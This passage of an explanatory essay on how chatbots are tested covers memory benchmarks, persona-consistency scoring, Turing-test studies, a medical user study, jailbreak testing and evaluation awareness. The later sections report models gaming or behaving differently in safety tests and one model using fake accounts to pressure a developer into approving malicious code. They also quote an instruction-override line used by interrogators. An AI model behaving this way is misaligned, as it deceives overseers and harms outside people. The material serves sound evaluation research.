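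Specialists may also differ from lay people in age, education or patience, and organisers can't assign expertise at random. They can instead teach a randomly chosen half of a group of lay judges how language models fail, then compare the two halves.

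## Memory and consistency as targets

An interrogator who knows nothing about medicine or economics can still check a chatbot's answers against the conversation. For example, a user who mentioned a daughter named Ana an hour ago knows the right answer to "What is my daughter's name?" The question's difficulty for the chatbot depends on where the software stored the name.

### Where a chatbot's memory lies

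A model doesn't change during a conversation, so Ana's name has to reach it as text in the prompt, either from the current conversation or from notes the software stored after earlier ones.

If the current conversation fits in the context window, the model has access to every word and only needs to find the relevant ones. The best models now do this very well. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results for a test in which the model must retrieve one of eight similar items hidden in a very long conversation. Astra scored 100 per cent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on those of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. An interrogation of 200 exchanges, at 150 tokens each, comes to 30,000 tokens, far fewer than in either range.

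OpenAI notes that summaries of text that no longer fits in the context window can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now also search the earlier text itself.

Stored notes can also fail because the software never writes a fact down, records it wrongly, or keeps it after it has stopped being true. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use such notes, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the software keeps a list of statements about the user and pastes the whole list into the prompt of each new conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) compares ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. It also shows a user at home who asks for takeaway food and gets restaurants in Singapore, because the notes still place the user on a trip that has ended. ChatGPT now revises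 its notes in the background as time passes.

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 in 2025 and 82.8 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The 2026 version scored 71.3 per cent at following preferences and 75.1 per cent at keeping its information current. Remembering can also do harm, and *PersistBench* tests whether a note turns up in a conversation where it doesn't belong and whether notes make a model too ready to agree with the user.

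### Telling forgetting, invention and contradiction apart

If the chatbot replies that the user never gave a daughter's name, it has forgotten. If it answers "Maria", it may have lost the name and guessed, or it may have had the name and used it badly. A few more questions can help to show which:

- *Ask about something the user never mentioned*, such as the name of a dog. If the chatbot answers "Biscuit", it invents details when it has none, and "Maria" may be an invention too.
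- *Repeat the original sentence and ask again.* If the chatbot now says "Ana", it can use the fact, and the fault probably lay in storing or finding it.
- *Quote two of the chatbot's own statements and ask which is right.* A single answer can show forgetting or invention, but a contradiction needs at least two claims that can't all be true.

The interrogator also needs to know which notes the chatbot has. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can start an unpersonalised temporary chat, which doesn't use existing memories or create new ones. In ordinary chats, a list of sources may appear below a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

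In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined the notes that memory systems keep to find where errors began. They generated long conversations for 20 imaginary users, ran them through six memory systems, and compared the results with the facts each system should have kept. MemOS, the best of the six, answered 67 per cent of questions correctly and gave wrong or invented answers to 15 per cent. It failed to answer the other 18 per cent because it didn't have the necessary fact.

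When a fact changed, the systems failed to update their notes in 37 to 94 per cent of cases, often because they had never stored the old version. They made a wrong update in at most about 1 per cent of cases.

The conversations also contained traps, which were false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. MemOS stored 74 per cent of the facts it should have but ignored only 45 per cent of the traps, while Memobase ignored 81 per cent of the traps but stored only 15 per cent of the facts. A test that measured only forgetting would therefore favour a system that stores nearly everything, including falsehoods. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced all the final answers, so a newer model might make better use of the same stored information.

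### How well current systems remember

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LoCoMo and LongMemEval as the two most widely used public benchmarks of long-term conversational memory. In both, a system processes a finished series of conversations and then answers questions about them. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that LoCoMo's ten histories average 27 sessions and about 21,000 tokens. It lists 500 questions for the standard version of LongMemEval, each with a history of about 48 sessions and 104,000 tokens, and histories of about a million tokens for a longer version.

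Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, tested a system called SoMem, in which the model arranges its notes in linked documents and can look up the original conversations. These are their results on the standard version of LongMemEval, in per cent:

| What the question requires | GPT-6 Luna, whole history | GPT-6 Luna with SoMem | DeepSeek V4 Flash with SoMem |
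|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the user stated | 90 | 99 | 100 |
| Something the chatbot said | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| A fact that later changed | 92 | 78 | 91 |
| A user's preference | 53 | 73 | 77 |
| Reasoning about time | 42 | 73 | 90 |
| Combining several sessions | 51 | 59 | 83 |
| All questions | 65.8 | 76.5 | 90.2 |

Even GPT-6 Luna, which ran without extended reasoning, recalls a single statement almost perfectly. A question such as "How many books have I finished this year?" is much harder when the user mentioned the books in five different conversations. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports the same weakness in Maximem Synap, a commercial system that scored 92.0 per cent on LongMemEval and 93.2 per cent on LoCoMo, but only 75.2 per cent on the LongMemEval questions that require information from several sessions.

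That paper also warns against comparing scores from different companies, because the scores depend on which model writes the answers and which one grades them. In the table, changing the answering model used with SoMem raised the total by almost 14 points.

The results are worse on BEAM-100K, a benchmark that also tests whether a system can handle conflicting statements and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the information. With GPT-6 Luna, SoMem scored 74 out of 100 for finding stated facts, 37 for handling contradictions and 24 for declining. None of the eight methods that Fu and colleagues compared scored above 52 for contradictions or 43 for declining. Extended reasoning generally improved the answers, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

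Even stronger models often make up answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measures how often a model answers a knowledge question wrongly when it should have said it didn't know. The rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

High benchmark scores may also reflect easy questions. According to *Chronos* (2026), most LoCoMo sessions fit in a modern context window, and the benchmark contains errors and doesn't test facts that change. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks ask for information that someone stated outright rather than information a listener would have to infer. Newer tests are more demanding. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks whether a system stops using facts that are no longer true, and *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what AI agents remember from their work on websites.

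Leading systems now rarely fail to recall one plainly stated fact, at least while the text is available to the model. But their memory still fails when a fact changes twice, when the parts of an answer are spread over several conversations, or when they are asked about something nobody said. An interrogator can easily create these conditions, and one with a limited number of questions should test them rather than ask for the daughter's name.

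### Three kinds of consistency

Besides internal consistency (no contradictions) and external consistency (true factual claims), a test can measure *retest consistency*, which means giving the same answer when a question is repeated. A chatbot can fail a retest without contradicting itself, for example by recommending one novel on Monday and another on Tuesday, but giving two different birth years for the same person is a contradiction.

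A test of internal consistency should allow a chatbot to withdraw a claim for a good reason. Suppose a chatbot recommends a walnut cake for a dinner party, and the user then mentions a guest with a nut allergy. The chatbot should withdraw the recommendation. To avoid counting this as a contradiction, a test can compare only the claims that the chatbot still stands by. The interrogator also has to check why the chatbot withdrew a claim, since new information or a sound argument is a good reason but a user's insistence is not.

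The same rule applies when a system corrects a mistake, for example by saying "I told you 1983, but I meant 1985." The first date may count against external consistency, but the system no longer claims it. If the test counted the correction as a contradiction, the system would score better by repeating the mistake.

A chatbot that gives vague answers, such as that it was born "some time in the eighties" and works "in an office", will hardly ever contradict itself. A test that only counts contradictions would give a perfect score to a chatbot that said nothing, so a test also has to measure how much the chatbot says.

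People also misremember. Someone who did marry may give the year of their wedding as 2017 and later as 2018. How strongly such a contradiction suggests a false identity depends on the *human baseline*, the scores of people who take the same test.

### PICon: an interrogation in three stages

Researchers increasingly use models with invented identities in place of human participants, for example as simulated patients in medical training. *PICON* (Kim, Im et al., 2026) tested how consistent such personas are. Its method draws on three principles from a 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police: ask follow-up questions that build logically on earlier answers, confront the subject with outside facts, and ask repeatedly about the same events. The study borrowed only this logic and used no coercion or deception.

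A session has three stages:

1. *Get to know*: ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international social survey, on matters such as birth year, children and work.
2. *Main interrogation*: 40 questions from GPT-5, which follows up the answers. A witness who mentions a job may have to name the company, then the manager, then the route to work.
3. *Retest*: the first ten questions again.

The first two stages make up the 50 turns of a session, which take a person 40 to 60 minutes.

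During the session, GPT-5.1 picks out claims that a web search can check. If a witness claims to teach CS 161 at Berkeley, the software looks up the course and asks the witness to confirm that it has found the right one. The accuracy score excludes claims that the witness doesn't confirm. The search checks that Berkeley offers the course, not that this witness teaches it, so a false life story can pass if its details are real. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the whole record.

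The internal score combines two shares. *Cooperativeness*, C, is the share of turns in which the witness gives a substantive answer. The *non-contradiction rate*, N, is the share of turns after the first substantive answer that don't contradict anything the witness said earlier. The score is their *harmonic mean*, an average that stays closer to the lower value:

internal consistency = 2 × C × N / (C + N)

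With C = 0.9 and N = 0.8, the score is 1.44 / 1.7, or about 0.85, almost the same as the ordinary average. A system that evades nine questions in ten and never contradicts itself has C = 0.1 and N = 1. Its ordinary average is 0.55, but its score is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18.

External consistency is also a harmonic mean, combining *coverage*, the share of turns with a claim to check, and the *non-refutation rate*, which falls when searches refute the witness's claims. The retest score is the share of the ten repeated questions that get matching answers.

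Kim and colleagues interrogated 63 people and eight groups of ten personas. Two of the groups used specially trained models, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, and a third used Character.ai, a commercial service. The other five groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash with persona prompts.

| Group | N | C | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
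| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

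No group matched the people on all three scores. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did, but people still scored highest on internal consistency because they answered more of the questions. The people's rate of 0.94 means that the average person contradicted an earlier answer about three times in a session, so an interrogator who took one contradiction as proof of a false identity would accuse many honest people.

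The external scores are low partly because much of a person's life can't be checked online. People made checkable claims in only 51 per cent of turns, with a non-refutation rate of 0.95. Character.ai's personas made them in 66 per cent of turns and scored higher than people, even though their non-refutation rate was only 0.79.

On the retest, people lost points for replies such as "I already answered that", which the grader marked as inconsistent. The worst personas changed basic facts, such as a birth year from 1999 to 1944, even though their first answers were still in the prompt. When the researchers asked the same questions in a new conversation, Descriptive Persona's score fell from 0.98 to 0.82 and Twin 2K 500's from 0.95 to 0.79. Some of the agreement within a session may therefore come from copying the earlier answer.

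The researchers give examples of four types of failure:

- *Direct contradiction*: a retired school librarian later says that she works at an elementary school.
- *Contradiction across several answers*: a persona names its spouse, says that this person died in 2004, and gives 2018 as the year of the marriage. Any two of these statements could be true together.
- *Invented entity*: a persona gives the address of a tour company's website, but the domain isn't registered.
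- *False detail about something real*: a persona names a degree that an existing business school doesn't offer.

Ten personas are a small sample. When the researchers drew further samples from the Descriptive Persona collection, its internal score averaged 0.83 instead of 0.73. That difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth persona groups in the table. The researchers recruited the 63 volunteers through chains of acquaintances and paid them $30 each. Most were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were over-represented.

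The automated grader was fairly accurate. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.89 among the annotators themselves. However, taken literally, the grader's instructions treat an honest correction as a contradiction, because the new answer conflicts with the old one.

### Should evasion lower the score?

Some penalty for not answering is necessary, because a persona that won't answer is useless as a substitute for a human participant. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM had done well in their developers' consistency tests, but under PICon they often gave replies unrelated to the question.

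The harmonic mean, however, treats evasion and contradiction as equally bad. A chatbot that answers 60 per cent of the questions without contradicting itself scores 0.75, and so does one that answers every question but contradicts itself in 40 per cent of turns, even though the first would be much safer for a patient to use.

Evasion also raises the non-contradiction rate, because turns without an answer still count in its denominator. If a witness gives ten substantive answers in 50 turns and half of them contradict earlier answers, its rate is still about 0.9. If all contradictions occurred in substantive answers, the group averages would imply a contradiction in about 7 per cent of people's answers and 20 per cent of Consistent LLM's. The other four groups that beat people on the uncorrected rate would still beat them, at 3 to 5 per cent. This correction is rough, because OpenCharacter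 had more contradictions than substantive answers, so some contradictions must have occurred in other replies.

A single score can also hide opposite behaviours. In a smaller experiment with one persona from each group, Kim and colleagues spent the whole session on one topic, such as education. The average internal score fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64, depending on the topic. Some personas stopped giving useful answers, while others kept answering but made up details that weren't in their profiles and later contradicted them.

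Not answering is sometimes the right response. PICon's questions can be as intrusive as a request for a spouse's full legal name, and the people in the study gave no substantive answer in 14 per cent of turns. PICon also counts "I don't know" as evasion, so a persona whose profile doesn't mention a thesis supervisor can raise its score by inventing one and sticking to the name. A researcher may want that from a simulated student, but inventing facts would be dangerous in a chatbot that gives medical advice.

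A fairer report would give C and N separately and sort the unanswered questions into refusals, admissions of ignorance and irrelevant replies. Irrelevant replies should always count against the witness. A refusal or an "I don't know" should count only if the witness had the information and no good reason to withhold it.

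## Natural conversation and questions that expose weaknesses

A PICon session is unlike ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot forty questions about its life and then ask again for its year of birth. But most ordinary conversations are easy, so a test that stays close to ordinary use may never include the rare ones that go badly.

Suppose a chatbot often fails to warn users that two particular medicines are dangerous together. Then

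rate of this failure in use = P(both medicines come up) × P(no warning, given that they come up)

Suppose one conversation in 200,000 mentions both medicines, and the chatbot gives no warning in 40 per cent of those. The failure then happens once in 500,000 conversations, and testers who hold 10,000 natural conversations have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who mentions both medicines on purpose has a 92 per cent chance of seeing it within five attempts. But those attempts measure only how often the chatbot omits the warning, not how often real users mention both medicines, so the tester doesn't know whether the failure will happen every day or once in ten years.

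### The San Diego imitation games

The San Diego experiments show what people ask when they try to identify a machine and nobody tells them how. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each of the 284 people played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

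The *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI as the human. If interrogators were guessing, it would be 50 per cent.

| AI witness | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA 3.1, with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.1, no persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
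| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a control to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Inattentive interrogators would judge any model to be the human about 50 per cent of the time, including ELIZA. They chose ELIZA only 23 per cent of the time, which shows that they could usually tell a weak program from a person. Some who chose it did so because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic.

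The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The plainer prompt already included the information that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator, along with recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

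The 73 per cent figure therefore applies to GPT-4.5 with one particular prompt. The researchers chose that prompt because it did best of five in an earlier trial, so a typical persona prompt might do worse. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

A win rate that isn't significantly below 50 per cent counts as a pass in this study. The evidence of a pass is strong for GPT-4.5, which interrogators chose over the real person in most games. It is weaker for LLaMA among the undergraduates. LLaMA won 45 per cent of its 108 games with them, so their true accuracy in telling it from a person could have been anywhere from about 45 to 64 per cent.

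Five minutes might also have been too short, so the researchers ran a 15-minute version with 205 new Prolific workers and 396 games. Nobody could stop early, and the median conversation with each witness had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. LLaMA had won 65 per cent among Prolific workers in the shorter games. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but the difference could easily be chance. Interrogators still did no better than guessing against GPT-5 or LLaMA.

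### Common questions and revealing ones

The interrogators mostly talked as they might with any stranger. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games, they made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50 per cent, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A game could fall into several of these categories.

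Interrogators were right most often in games where they used some of the rarer strategies, such as typing random letters or nonsense words, or trying to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that the training data contain much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily imitate it.

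These figures are correlations, and the odd remarks may not have caused the better results. Suppose that one interrogator in five is skilled and is right 70 per cent of the time, whatever they ask, while the rest are right 45 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is then 50 per cent. If the skilled interrogators make half of all the odd remarks, accuracy in games with an odd remark will be 57.5 per cent, even though the remarks have no effect. Jones and Bergen raise this possibility. They also found that undergraduates were more accurate than Prolific workers with all but one of the strategies, which suggests that the interrogator mattered as well as the question.

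To settle whether odd remarks expose chatbots better than small talk does, experimenters could give such remarks to a randomly chosen half of the interrogators and tell the other half to make small talk. Participants' self-rated knowledge of language models had no consistent effect on accuracy in either the short or the long games.

The interrogators most often cited the witness's style of writing (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent) as the reason for their verdict. Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited how the witness dealt with questions, or when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

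Nonsense words may reveal that a chatbot is a machine, but they don't test whether it gives good advice. Natural conversations can be much more informative about that, even though they reveal very little in an imitation game.

### When a good model gives users poor results

The best evidence for realistic testing comes from a medical experiment in Nature Medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to treat as if they were happening at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

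Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

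When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions.

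The transcripts show that information was lost both when users described the problem and when they chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details, and the user supplied them later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, which is only slightly higher, so users weren't good at picking out the right ones.

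The models also made mistakes. Two users gave very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

An interrogator who questioned only the models would have missed most of this, however hard the questions. The failure was common, and much of it came from what users left out and what they did with the answers. Experiments by Laban and colleagues, in which scores fell when instructions arrived in pieces, show only part of this problem because the simulated user eventually supplied every fact.

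Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20 per cent on the scenario itself. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a scenario didn't predict how well people would name its conditions. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

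The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on their own. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would grow. Their participants also weren't ill. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to ask again, but they may be frightened or in pain.

Real use can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff began using it, it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use.

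### Rare failures and people who look for them

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a chatbot that holds ten million a day will produce it about ten times a day. Testers would need about three million natural conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A misspelt name hardly matters, but ten cases a day is a lot if the chatbot is telling people with a bleed around the brain to lie down, and the developer can't wait for those cases to turn up in a sample.

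The frequency of a failure in ordinary use is also a poor guide to what happens when someone is looking for it. In the equation for the two medicines, a malicious user can raise the first factor from one in 200,000 to a probability of 1 by choosing what to type. That person can try again after every refusal and publish whatever works, so that other people need no skill to repeat it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has experts search for such weaknesses, including *universal jailbreaks*, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's summary of AISI's first trends report, the time the experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

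Ordinary users hardly ever try to build a universal jailbreak, so a model that resists experts for minutes and one that resists them for hours could look the same in a million everyday chats. The difference matters to a developer deciding how much to rely on the safeguards, although the number of hours doesn't show how many people will try to break them.

Deliberate questions are also better for checking a repair. If a developer changes the chatbot so that it warns about the two medicines, 50 conversations that mention both can show whether the failure rate has dropped well below 40 per cent. The developer would need ten million natural conversations to encounter the two medicines 50 times.

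### When a model recognises the test

Strange questions can also reveal that the conversation is a test, and the model may then behave differently than it does with users. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. It doesn't undermine an imitation game, in which the prompt usually tells the model about the test, but it is a serious problem when testers want to know whether a model will be honest or careful with people who aren't testing it.

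Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so this evidence may become less reliable.

A report of evaluation awareness should state how often the model suspects a test in real use as well as in tests, because both rates are needed to judge whether it can tell the two apart. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 per cent of test conversations. If it also does so in 90 per cent of real conversations, its suspicion barely distinguishes the two, and its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. But if it does so in only 1 per cent of real conversations, it could behave well in almost every test and differently in almost all real conversations.

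Several measurements suggest that models' awareness of being tested has become more common, though they come from different tests and don't form a single trend. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported rates of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

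Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in such a test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model may mention its suspicions less often even if it has just as many.

Several experiments have changed how aware a model is that it is being tested and measured the effect on its behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Anthropic researchers found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation, and weakened that pattern while the model ran. According to the system card (the developer's safety report on a model) that Ivanov quotes, the model then mentioned tests less often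 and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so damage from tampering with the model doesn't explain the result on its own. In both cases, the model looked safer in the original test than it did when it was less aware of being tested.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, in which the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

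Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models knew about the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the test measured raised the rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. A contrived test can therefore make a system look worse than it is, because the model may be solving a different problem from the one the testers intended.

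In a small experiment from November 2026, peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53. The drop for Fable 5.2 seems to contradict the finding that a bare announcement changes little. But because the added line also hinted strongly at the benchmark's purpose, the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose matters most. It comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

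Evaluation awareness makes good results especially hard to interpret. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software whose owners had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. Both explanations predict the same good behaviour, so repeating the same test wouldn't show which is right.

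The model's bad behaviour is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do real damage.

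### Hard questions inside ordinary tasks

Testers can keep some of the advantages of both approaches by putting a difficult question inside a task that a real user might bring. Take the user whose daughter is called Ana. After an hour, the tester can ask for a message for her birthday cake instead of asking for her name. A chatbot that has lost the name might write "Happy birthday, Maria", leave a gap, or ask. To see whether it invents details, the tester can ask for the wording of a name tag for the family's dog, whose name never came up. Neither request looks like a memory test, and the tester can check the response to both.

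The plastic surgeon's question about a patient with an HbA1c of 9 works the same way. Its false premise makes it difficult, but it reads like a message from a busy doctor.

Disguising a question within ordinary conversation takes more turns than asking it directly. If a direct question takes one turn and a disguised one takes ten, an interrogation of 200 turns has room for 200 direct questions or 20 disguised ones. For a weakness that appears in 5 per cent of attempts, the 20 disguised questions have a 64 per cent chance of revealing it, while the 200 direct ones would almost certainly do so. It therefore makes sense to search with direct questions first, then use disguised ones on whatever weaknesses they find.

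Testers also have to check whether the disguise makes a difference, which they can do by giving a chatbot the same problem openly and in disguise, in separate conversations. If it fails 5 per cent of the open questions and 15 per cent of the disguised ones, the open test made it look better than it is. About 140 conversations of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. However, the disguised question may be harder, since the chatbot has to realise that the cake needs a name. A third set of conversations, with the disguised task and a note about what it tests, would help to separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of recognising the test.

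Real conversations can supply the ordinary part of the test. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes the openings of past user conversations, has a new model continue them, and checks the results for known kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's comparison of this method with traditional tests describes much the same tradeoff as the medicine example. Traditional tests can target behaviour that is extremely rare in use, but they may contain obvious signs of a test. The replayed conversations are representative and seem to reduce evaluation awareness considerably, but they reveal only problems that occur above a certain frequency.

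A replay is also realistic only until the new model takes over. The user's earlier messages were replies to an older model, and nobody knows how that user would have answered the new one. The method would miss a failure like the one Bean and colleagues found, in which people received a correct suggestion and didn't act on it.

Testers could reach rarer failures by changing one detail of a real conversation. In a conversation about a headache, for example, they might add that it came on within seconds, which can be a sign of a bleed around the brain. The rest of the text would still be a real user's. Someone would have to check that the new detail fits, because an inconsistent story might reveal the test.

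The questions can also come from studying how people naturally ask them. AISI's RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when someone asks. AISI based it on how real users try to find out, in five languages and in both text and speech. Such a benchmark covers questions that people do ask, but not the ones a determined interrogator would invent.

If a test deliberately includes many rare situations, testers can correct for this afterwards. Suppose that 1 per cent of a chatbot's medical conversations concern emergencies, but half of the test conversations do. The chatbot fails in 20 per cent of the emergencies and 2 per cent of the rest. Its failure rate in the test is 11 per cent, but the estimate for ordinary use is

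0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.18%.

Both the 20 per cent and the 2.18 per cent are worth reporting. A hospital can use the first to know what to expect in an emergency and the second to know how often users will meet a failure of any kind. The calculation works only if the testers know how common emergencies are and the test emergencies resemble real ones. It can't predict what someone trying to make the system fail will do.

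No single method covers everything, and developers now use several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and *adversarial auditing*, in which auditors try to make a model misbehave. None of these gives members of the public a difficult task to complete with the system, as Bean and colleagues did. Such studies need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, excluding the cost of the doctors' and researchers' work. Experts could use deliberate questioning to find the situations in which a chatbot is weakest, write them up as scenarios, and then have members of the public talk to the chatbot in those scenarios.

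## Which failures count, and what fairness requires

Once testers have a list of failures, someone has to decide which ones count. Suppose a hospital tests a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines and finds three faults. The chatbot miscounts the letters in "paracetamol". It can't describe the taste of coffee from experience. And when a patient misspells the name of a drug, it gives the dose of a different drug with a similar name.

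Rejecting the chatbot because of the letters or the coffee would be unfair to the system, since neither matters for the job. But patients will go on making spelling mistakes, so ignoring the wrong dose because they ought to spell correctly would be unfair to them. To be fair to both the system and the people who rely on the verdict, a test must not fail the system for irrelevant reasons or excuse its real weaknesses. These aims often conflict, because each kind of failure that testers agree to ignore makes them less likely to reject a good system but more likely to approve a bad one.

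### French's argument about human experience

The best-known argument that the Turing test is unfair to machines is in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, by the psychologist Robert French (1990). French imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and albatrosses would all fail, because the test is for flying like a seagull rather than for flying in general.

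French thought the Turing test had the same defect, for these reasons:

1. A lifetime of human experience creates unconscious associations between concepts.
2. The answers to some questions depend on these associations. French called such questions *subcognitive*.
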